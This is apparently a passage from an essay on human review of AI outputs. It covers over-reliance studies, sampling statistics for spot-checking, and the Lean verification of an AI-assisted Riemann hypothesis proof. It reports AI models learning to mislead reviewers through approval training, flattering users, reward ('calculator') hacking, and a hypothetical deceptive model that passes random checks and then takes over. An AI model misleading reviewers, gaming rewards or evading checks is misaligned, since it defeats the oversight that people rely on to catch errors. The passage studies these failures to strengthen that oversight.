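When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who thought a citation supported CORA gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. These numbers are small, and the cause isn't certain, because physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Still, the physicians in those 15 cases had looked at a source, judged that it supported the answer, and ended up wrong. Fok and Weld's thesis should therefore be qualified, because people can feel that they have verified an answer when they haven't.

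CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736 answers (87.5%), a higher rate than the physicians achieved with its help. This raises the question of whether they should simply have accepted its answers.

Researchers usually grade reliance by outcome, so accepting a wrong answer always counts as a mistake. This has odd results. If two loan applicants have identical details and the AI gives the same advice on both, but only one repays, accepting the advice counts as right once and wrong once. Fok and Weld prefer to grade reliance by strategy, asking whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, a physician who defers to CORA is acting sensibly even when its advice is wrong.

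Grading by strategy is a good way to decide who should answer the question. It's less suitable when the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, because a reviewer who always defers catches none.

The physicians' first answers were correct in 48 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong. A second person who looked at every disagreement would have seen at least those 48 errors and reviewed between 219 and 263 of the 736 answers, depending on how often the physician and CORA gave different wrong answers. The joint discussions in mammography screening work in much the same way.

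Reviewers also need to take care when they agree with the AI's conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine the AI's reasoning less closely in that case. In the CORA study, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first on 44 answers, and none of those ended up right.

People can spot some of an AI's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw AI ratings, some of which were deliberately wrong. The experts agreed less with a wrong AI rating than with a correct one 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their ratings also improved with the AI's help.

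A reviewer who can't settle a disagreement should be able to say so, but AI advice seems to discourage this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to an AI almost stopped withholding judgement, even when its advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less, overrule it more and answer more accurately, but only partly restored their willingness to say they didn't know. A review form with only "approve" and "reject" would discourage reviewers further from saying they don't know.

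### Look for what is missing

*From Process to Evidence* distinguishes two kinds of error in AI-drafted legal documents. An *error of commission* is something wrong in the text that the reviewer can look up, such as an invented court case or a misquoted source. An *error of omission* is something missing, such as an important fact or a binding decision that the draft should have cited. The paper argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in the draft points to it.

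The kind of review most people imagine is not enough. A lawyer could confirm that every case in a draft is real and correctly quoted, and still file an argument that a higher court has already rejected. One New York judge has called the failure to follow controlling appellate decisions a major problem with AI-generated filings.

AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting parts of it. Nine general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools then reviewed the papers. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the eleven caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

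In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of what they had registered in advance. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. None of the systems flagged the omissions.

The models in this test date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The test covered only psychology, and it didn't count false alarms, so a system could do well partly by flagging everything. An AI also matched the reported errors to the planted ones, with only some checks by hand. Since no people reviewed the papers, the test doesn't show whether a person would have found the seven that were missed.

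Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statement, and I agree. Readers expect to find that statement, so they can notice its absence without rerunning the experiment. The claim that only redoing the work reveals omissions is therefore too strong when the missing item is a standard one.

The court study suggests that such lists are useful. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests for default judgment, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The unaided students, who worked through an explicit checklist, rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. Worledge and colleagues think the checklist probably helped, though the students also had more time than court staff.

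A checklist can remind a lawyer to look for binding decisions, but someone still has to search the law again to find out which ones exist. The first step of the procedure can help a little. If the lawyer writes down, before reading the draft, which decisions they expect to see in it, a missing one is much easier to notice.

### Record the reason

The evidence that writing down the reason for a verdict helps is indirect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites earlier research in which holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced over-reliance. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection also reduced over-reliance. Neither result shows the effect of only requiring people to write a reason.

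*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with an AI that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often skipped understanding the task and copied whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over a false claim and accepted it anyway. If reviewers had to write down why they hesitated, a second person could at least look into the doubt.

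A useful record contains the reviewer's first view, the sources they opened, the verdict and any remaining doubts. If the reviewer writes only "Checked, looks fine", the next person can't check how they reached that verdict.

Records of first views also show whether reviewers can still form them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) discusses a study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, which found that doctors' unaided detection declined after they began using AI. An organisation that keeps only final verdicts could miss such a decline, because the AI's correct answers would hide it.

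### When training rewards approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the worry that training on approval makes a model better at winning approval but no better at the task. They reported that this had happened. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Their reviewers were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students who knew the programming language, who had ten minutes to judge each computer program. During training, the reward came from an automatic scorer that stood in for human approval. For the questions, the researchers tried one scorer built for that task and another built from people's general preferences between chatbot responses.

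| Task and reward | Reviewers' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the reviewers did worse than they would have by guessing between the two possible answers to each question. The models' own accuracy barely improved. The reviewers spent as much time as before on the questions and slightly more on the programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

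This result is now hard to defend as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, although many people took it that way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the scorer for the questions was never given the passage. Its scores could therefore reflect only how good the argument for an answer sounded, not whether the answer was right. The software had also cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases, so it had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

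Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using full passages and a newer model. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld information again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance, and its reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So the older model may also have been part of the cause. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, because human reviewers often have too little information too.

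The replication covers only one of the table's three rows and had no human reviewers. Nobody appears to have repeated the task-specific training with the faults fixed. The scorer in that training also lacked the passage, so the rise from 42.9% to 58.5% is weak evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is less clear because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a less severe fault.

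Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When one user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, the model praised the idea. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which people's preferences can push a model towards this kind of agreement.

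Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models' wrong answers misled the reviewers far less often, which is another reason to ask what a model's training rewarded.

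## How many outputs to check and what a clean sample proves

The law students in the court experiment had up to ten minutes for each case. A model can produce thousands of outputs in that time, so most reviewers can check only a few of them and have to decide what those few show about the rest.

You can check a model's answers if they are what Hubinger calls *verifiable*, meaning that for any one of them, you can ask a person with the right information what they would have said. In Christiano's scheme, that person is someone who has read Z. You can ask about a large random sample instead of every answer. If the person agrees with about 97% of the sample, they would probably agree with about 97% of the other answers too.

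This works even when people use the model for something quite unlike its training. Hubinger's example is GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict web text, which people then used to run fantasy role-playing games. Its accuracy on web text was poor evidence of how well it would run a game, but a random sample of its turns in real games would have been good evidence, as long as somebody could judge them.

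A model's outputs are verifiable only if, for every question people ask it, there is some way to justify the right answer from what people already know. A sample of checked outputs measures the model's agreement with the reviewer, so an error they share counts as a success.

### Is this just a validation set?

Developers routinely keep some examples, called a *validation set*, out of training and test the finished model on them. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked Hubinger how random checking differed from this.

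Shah imagined a model that forecasts COVID cases using a simple rule of about 10% growth a day until it receives news that somebody has factored RSA-2048, a number that is extremely hard to factor. Every check before that day would find nothing wrong. The model would then predict a billion cases so that everyone hides at home while it takes over.

Hubinger answered that a model has less freedom to misbehave if people check its answers at random than if they trust them. Shah replied that this is what a validation set does, so it needs no new word. If you decide at random whether to check an answer or just use it, you split the real cases into a validation set and the rest, and the ordinary statistical guarantee applies.

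By the end they agreed on the statistical point that the checked cases have to resemble the cases the model handles in use, though the training examples don't. Shah said that a match between training and validation matters for the model's capability, while a match between validation and deployment matters for safety.

They still disagreed about how the reviewer should check. Hubinger wanted to let the reviewer accept the model's answer if its justification was convincing. Shah was surprised that Hubinger would rely on the assumption that whatever convinces a person is true. Hubinger was also worried about this assumption, but pointed out that other proposals for supervising AI depend on a similar one. In the experiment with AI explanations described earlier, readers missed roughly six in ten wrong answers, which supports Shah's doubt. A reviewer who wants the statistical guarantee should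 work out an answer before reading the model's.

Neither of them had a full solution to the RSA-2048 example. Random checks that continue while people use the model will reveal the change in behaviour, but perhaps only after it has done damage.

OpenAI has tested how much it helps to sample from realistic use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time when a rate changed by at least half, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. Assuming that the new model would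 behave like the last one worked about as well overall, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward without doing the task properly. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which supports Shah and Hubinger's conclusion that the checked cases must match real use. AI graders judged all the replies, so the study is evidence about sampling and not about human reviewers.

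### How many checks it takes

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, s the reviewer's sensitivity (the share of wrong outputs they recognise as wrong) and n the number of outputs they check at random. A single check catches an error with probability p × s, so it fails to catch one with probability 1 − ps. Multiplying this over n independent checks gives:

chance of catching at least one error = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

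The table shows the results when 1% of outputs are wrong.

| Reviewer sensitivity | Chance that 300 checks catch an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 81% | 91% | 369 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 40% | 70% | 748 |

The 81% estimate is for people who judged facts about threatened animals from three relevant paragraphs, and the 40% estimate is for people who judged them from an AI explanation. A single judgement was faster with an explanation, at 25.4 seconds compared with 33.0 for the paragraphs. But to have a 95% chance of catching an error, a reviewer would need 748 judgements with explanations, or about 5.3 hours, and only 369 with paragraphs, or about 3.4 hours.

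Even these figures may be optimistic, because about 30% of the answers in that experiment were wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, cites a 2005 study that found people often miss rare items in visual searches. When only one output in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer may therefore recognise a smaller share of the errors. An organisation can estimate s by planting known errors in the reviewer's work, although Lijo warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

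The same formula gives the meaning of a clean sample, one in which the reviewer finds no errors. Setting (1 − ps)^n to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate:

p < 3 / (n × s), approximately, at 95% confidence

After 300 checks that find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 1% if the reviewer never misses an error and about 2% if they miss half. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, 300 checks would find no errors less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be zero or just under the limit.

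Checking a sample also leaves most errors uncorrected. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. A reviewer who finds and corrects all three still leaves 97 wrong outputs in use.

Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. If they reject 5% of them, 300 checks will turn up about 15 false alarms along with the three real errors, so someone has to recheck each rejection.

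Vets have to solve nearly the same problem when they test a herd for disease. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, lists methods for choosing how many animals to test when the test misses some infected ones, and describes one that also allows for false alarms. Stevenson warns that animals from the same farm tend to be alike, so testing several of them provides less information than testing the same number from different farms. To make up for this, vets multiply the sample size they would otherwise need by:

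D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of animals from each farm and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. A model's outputs can cluster in the same way, for instance when it misreads one document and gives several wrong answers about it. If a reviewer checks ten answers about each of 30 documents and ρ is 0.2, then D is 2.8, so the 300 checks give only as much information as 300 / 2.8, or about 107, independent checks. A perfect reviewer's chance of catching an error falls from 95% to roughly 66%.

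### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to Christiano that a model could fail just rarely enough to get through its checks. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of a model's answers and people then use the model 10,000 times. Each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, and the reviewers would recognise a catastrophic answer at once.

- It passes every check with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, which is about e^−0.1, or 90%.
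- It fails at least once in use with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, which is about 1 − e^−1, or 63%.

Suppose a model fails on average once in 10,000 outputs, reviewers check 1,000 outputs, and people then use the model 10,000 times. The chance that the model passes every check and then fails at least once in use is about 57%. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure in advance, the reviewers would need to check about 30,000 outputs, three times the number of uses. The percentages stay almost the same for any large number N if there are N checks, 10N uses and a failure rate of 1/(10N). Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo that a deceptive model could exploit this.

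Random checks therefore give *average-case assurance*, which is about how often a model fails on the kind of cases the reviewer sampled. They don't give *worst-case assurance*, which is a claim that the model won't fail unacceptably on any input it might receive. Average-case assurance is enough when failures are cheap. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong and each wrong answer costs £100, the average cost is a penny per use. If a wrong answer can cost £1 billion, the same failure rate costs £100,000 per use, and a sample of a few hundred outputs can't rule out a failure rate that low.

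AI developers face this problem in their own safety tests. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They mention a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or one in every thousand uses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that even a million runs without a failure, on templates for maths problems, left an upper limit of 0.00053%, or about one failure in 190,000 runs.

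Reichherzer and colleagues have a way to measure rare failures with far fewer checks. Their main example is a small model given extra training to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. It occasionally writes an ordinary comparison instead, and an attacker could learn something about the secret from how long that comparison takes. A sample of 2,000 runs typically contains no ordinary comparisons.

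1. *Amplify.* They compare the model before and after the extra training, and see how the training changed the probability of each next word. They then reverse this change and keep going past the original model, until the failure is common.
2. *Locate.* They find a suitable amount of amplification, at which failures are common but the failure rate hasn't begun to level off. This step needs nobody to label any outputs.
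3. *Estimate.* They label about 1,000 outputs from the amplified model, then calculate how quickly the failure rate would fall as the amplification is undone.

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 amplified outputs failed, or about 12%. The finished model was 5.5 steps away, so if each step toward it divided the failure rate by five (an invented figure), it would fail about once in 58,000 uses. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct measurement, which could take hundreds of thousands of runs.

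Their labels came from a program, but a person could label 1,000 short outputs in a few days. But the method has two serious limits for a reviewer. It requires the full word probabilities from both versions of the model, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model. It also measures only failures somebody has already thought of, so it wouldn't reveal Kokotajlo's catastrophic answer unless the reviewer knew what to look for.

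Rare failures can also come from unusual questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as more questions are tested, and the paper uses this trend to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many questions as were tested.

A clean test record also proves less when an AI agent can retry a task, especially if it keeps its progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages. Suppose testers start the agent at each stage ten times and it always fails. They want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task in use is no more than 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support that conclusion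 for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, they support it for only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in use than in the tests, which the tests can't show.

### Letting the model's confidence decide what to check

A reviewer who checks outputs at random spends most of their time on correct ones. Checking the outputs the model is least sure about seems more efficient.

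*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much work this saves on six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and checking whether an account's closing balance matches its transactions. Four models did the tasks in three setups. In the *plain* setup, the models were asked only for the answer. In the *governed* setup, they were also asked to cite a source and state their confidence for each item. The *verified* setup added a second pass in which the model checked its own work.

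Ahuja then calculated what share of the items a person would have to review, starting with the least confident, to leave no more than 1% wrong.

| Setup | Share to review, with hindsight | Share to review, in practice | Kept to the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Governed | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 |
| Verified | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 |

The hindsight column uses the ideal confidence threshold, which a real reviewer couldn't find without already knowing where the errors are. For the practical column, Ahuja chose the threshold on half of the cases and applied it to the other half, as a firm would after a pilot project. The plain setup gives no confidence scores, so the reviewer has no basis for skipping anything.

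Halving the reviewer's work is a real gain, but the last column matters too. Ahuja describes the verified setup as the only one that failed to hold the limit, but the governed setup was hardly different, exceeding the limit in three cases out of 20. The verified setup's practical figure is also lower than its hindsight figure, which should be the least anyone can review while staying within the limit. The thresholds probably let reviewers skip too much.

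Stated confidence was also a weak guide to errors. In the governed setup, a randomly chosen right item had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. For summaries of real fund filings, the average was 52%. With a signal that weak, a reviewer who checked the least confident half of the items would find little more than half of the errors.

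This method also lets the model influence which of its outputs a person reads, and confident mistakes are the most likely to be missed. A reviewer can remedy this with fairly little work by also checking a random sample of the confident outputs. Suppose the reviewer corrects every error in the 4,900 least confident of 10,000 outputs. To keep errors to 1% of the total, the other 5,100 can contain no more than 100, or about 2%. A reviewer who never misses an error can establish this with 95% confidence by checking about 150 of the 5,100 at random and finding no errors.

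The reference answers can also be wrong. One of Ahuja's answer keys contained a mistake, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. Every automated check on the study passed, and Ahuja found the problem because a result looked implausible.

### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a short financial brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves far more time at first, but somebody will have to deal with the two wrong figures later, and Lijo argues that the calculation of time saved should include that work.

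Lijo's model of checking treats it as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. This makes the reviewer's sensitivity depend on how long they spend. Let c be the minutes an error costs if it escapes, R the minutes it takes to fix if the reviewer finds it, and q the share of drafts with an error. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above a threshold:

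q† = κ / (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q / q†). In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% contain an error, and about 50 seconds if 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer checks the better model's work less. A better model saves time, but it doesn't reduce the errors that go out until its own error rate falls below the threshold.

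This relies on convenient assumptions, including that a draft has at most one important error and that the reviewer knows the model's true error rate. If the search follows a different pattern, the share of errors that escape is no longer constant. In this example, an organisation would need 352 clean drafts before it could justify not checking at all, or about 700 if its reviewers miss half of the errors.

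Evidence about human reviewers suggests that checking uses up much, but not necessarily all, of the time AI saves. Lijo reanalysed GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 wrote a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If every draft were acceptable, the work would go 3.56 times faster. If the expert had to redo the 61% of drafts that weren't rated better than an expert's own work, it would go only 1.12 times faster. Even if a newer model wrote drafts instantly, the 109 minutes of review would limit the speedup to about 3.7 times. The calculation assumes that reviewers miss nothing.

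Other studies give mixed results. In one, consultants worked on a problem the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those given GPT-4 and some guidance on using it finished in 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. In a study by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% or 24% longer with early-2025 AI tools, depending on how you average the times. Neither study isolates the time people spent checking, so we can't tell how much checking contributed to these differences.

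Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, and Lijo says it provides no direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs containing nine figures and could look up the company accounts behind them. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and the reviewer was told this, it caught every error. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

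The model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. From this, Lijo calculates with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 2.1%. At the costs set in the experiment, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so reviewers could have skipped it. But the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo admits that counting them as independent is generous. If the correlation between briefs from the same set of filings were 0.2, the 140 briefs would be worth about 64 independent checks, slightly fewer than the 67 or so that Lijo's rule requires before reviewers can skip the full check.

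## Outputs too long for anyone to read: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Random checks work when a reviewer has many short outputs and can tolerate a few bad ones. A mathematical proof is a single output, and one wrong step can invalidate it. If a proof has 17 million lines and one of them contains a fatal error, a reviewer who reads 300 lines at random has about a 1 in 57,000 chance of finding it.

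The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, made a proof public. Alpöge had worked on the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof is correct, but it is so long that nobody has read all of it.

### What Alpöge released

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which you can picture as points on a plane, and a *zero* is an input at which the function equals 0. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial because they are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the vertical line where the real part is ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies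 the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value, and that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

The release also covers the same claim for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The release consists of 175,187 files in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Maier, the files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove the theorems) and no comments.

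Reading the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis at an assumed five seconds a line would take about 23,600 hours, or 12 working years, not counting the time needed to understand it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that a checking program called nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check it.

Alpöge didn't release a version in ordinary mathematical prose, at first explaining that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later Alpöge admitted this number was a "joke" and the real length was about 60,000 pages. Even 60,000 pages would take a reviewer a full working year at two minutes a page, which is very fast for mathematics.

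### What a proof checker settles

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could do this by hand in theory, but there are far too many steps. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* compares each step with a fixed set of rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow them.

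The kernel checks whether each step fits a permitted pattern, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Given "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", it can confirm that "12 is even" follows, because the three sentences fit such a pattern. If every step passes, the final statement follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions), no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it.

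Everything that makes a formal proof valid is in its files and the library they build on, so a reviewer doesn't need to know where the proof came from. That is a big advantage over the painting that might be a copy, because a reviewer can't judge the painting's originality without knowing its source.

A checker still can't show whether the statement it has checked is the one you care about, or why that statement is true. It also doesn't check any explanation in ordinary language that comes with the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That paper shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. A mathematician who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would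 be relying on a check of a different argument.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. It gives four questions to ask when someone says that a computer has checked a proof. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, worked through all four within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results.

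| Question | What happened with the Riemann proof | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it | Whether it means what mathematicians mean |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result | Very little |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two comparison programs confirmed it | Whether the reference copy is the right statement |
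| Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it | Whether the checkers could share a flaw |

*Compiling* means having Lean process all the code from start to finish. This requires no mathematical judgement, but it can require a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and few outsiders could have run the check without such help.

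The third question matters because a library this size could redefine a term somewhere in its files, so that the last line reads "Riemann hypothesis" but states something easier to prove. To rule this out, the volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and uses only Mathlib's definitions. They then used two programs to compare this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves.

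The fourth question is serious because people have found a bug in Lean's kernel that could have let a false proof through, and an AI trained to get proofs accepted might find another. In Kohli's experiment, a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. A panel of proof checkers could also share errors, but it is in a better position because different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, and two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound, so doubting that assumption would mean doubting most of the rest of mathematics too.

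*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author can cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part.

### The lines a person still has to read

A machine can't answer the first question, because no machine has an exact copy of what mathematicians mean. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

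That mistake is harmless in one way, because no proof of a false statement would ever compile. The dangerous mistake is to write a true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose somebody stated the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a short proof of it.

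For the Riemann proof, a person has about twenty lines to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them by removing one condition at a time to find out what it was for. In plain words, Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is:

*Take any complex number s at which the zeta function equals 0. Unless s is 1 or a negative even number, its real part is ½.*

The statement would be false without the condition about negative even numbers, because −2 is a zero and its real part isn't ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one, about −0.977. The first formal version of the hypothesis left out the condition that s is not 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers.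 It isn't 0, so leaving out that condition makes no difference.

This statement predates the proof. It comes from the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so the people who wrote it had no reason to make it easy for Alpöge and Claude to prove. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release and needed a fresh check. Two of them require a zero's real part to be greater than 0, which excludes zeros whose real part is exactly 0. Both statements would be false if the condition were "at least 0".

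The twenty lines also leave out definitions they depend on, because terms like "zeta function" are defined deeper in Mathlib. Someone who reads only those lines is trusting the people who checked the rest. Experts have reviewed this part of Mathlib, but many other theorems rely on definitions that haven't had that review. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines outside Mathlib. To check what Axiom, an AI company, proved about finite simple groups (the building blocks of symmetry), a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

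OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of them came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, anyone who looks can see that the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said the code did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

This debate is about what a proof should provide besides assurance that a result is true. Hardly anyone in it doubts that the Riemann hypothesis is now known to be true. Maier reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at "approximately zero".

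The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make the most developed objection in *After Math* (2026), which they wrote about the Navier–Stokes result. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use in further work. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormously complicated one without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI has made it possible to have a logical proof without an intelligible one, and De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution needs both.

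They don't think intelligibility is enough by itself either. They recall that some of William Thurston's brilliant geometric ideas came with incomplete proofs, which critics feared would hold the field back. A more recent example is a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that people could read but that turned out to be wrong. Alessandro Masullo wrote it without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it the same day Alpöge released the correct proof that people couldn't read. An expert had been reading Masullo's proof for months, but according to Torres, people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis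 itself.

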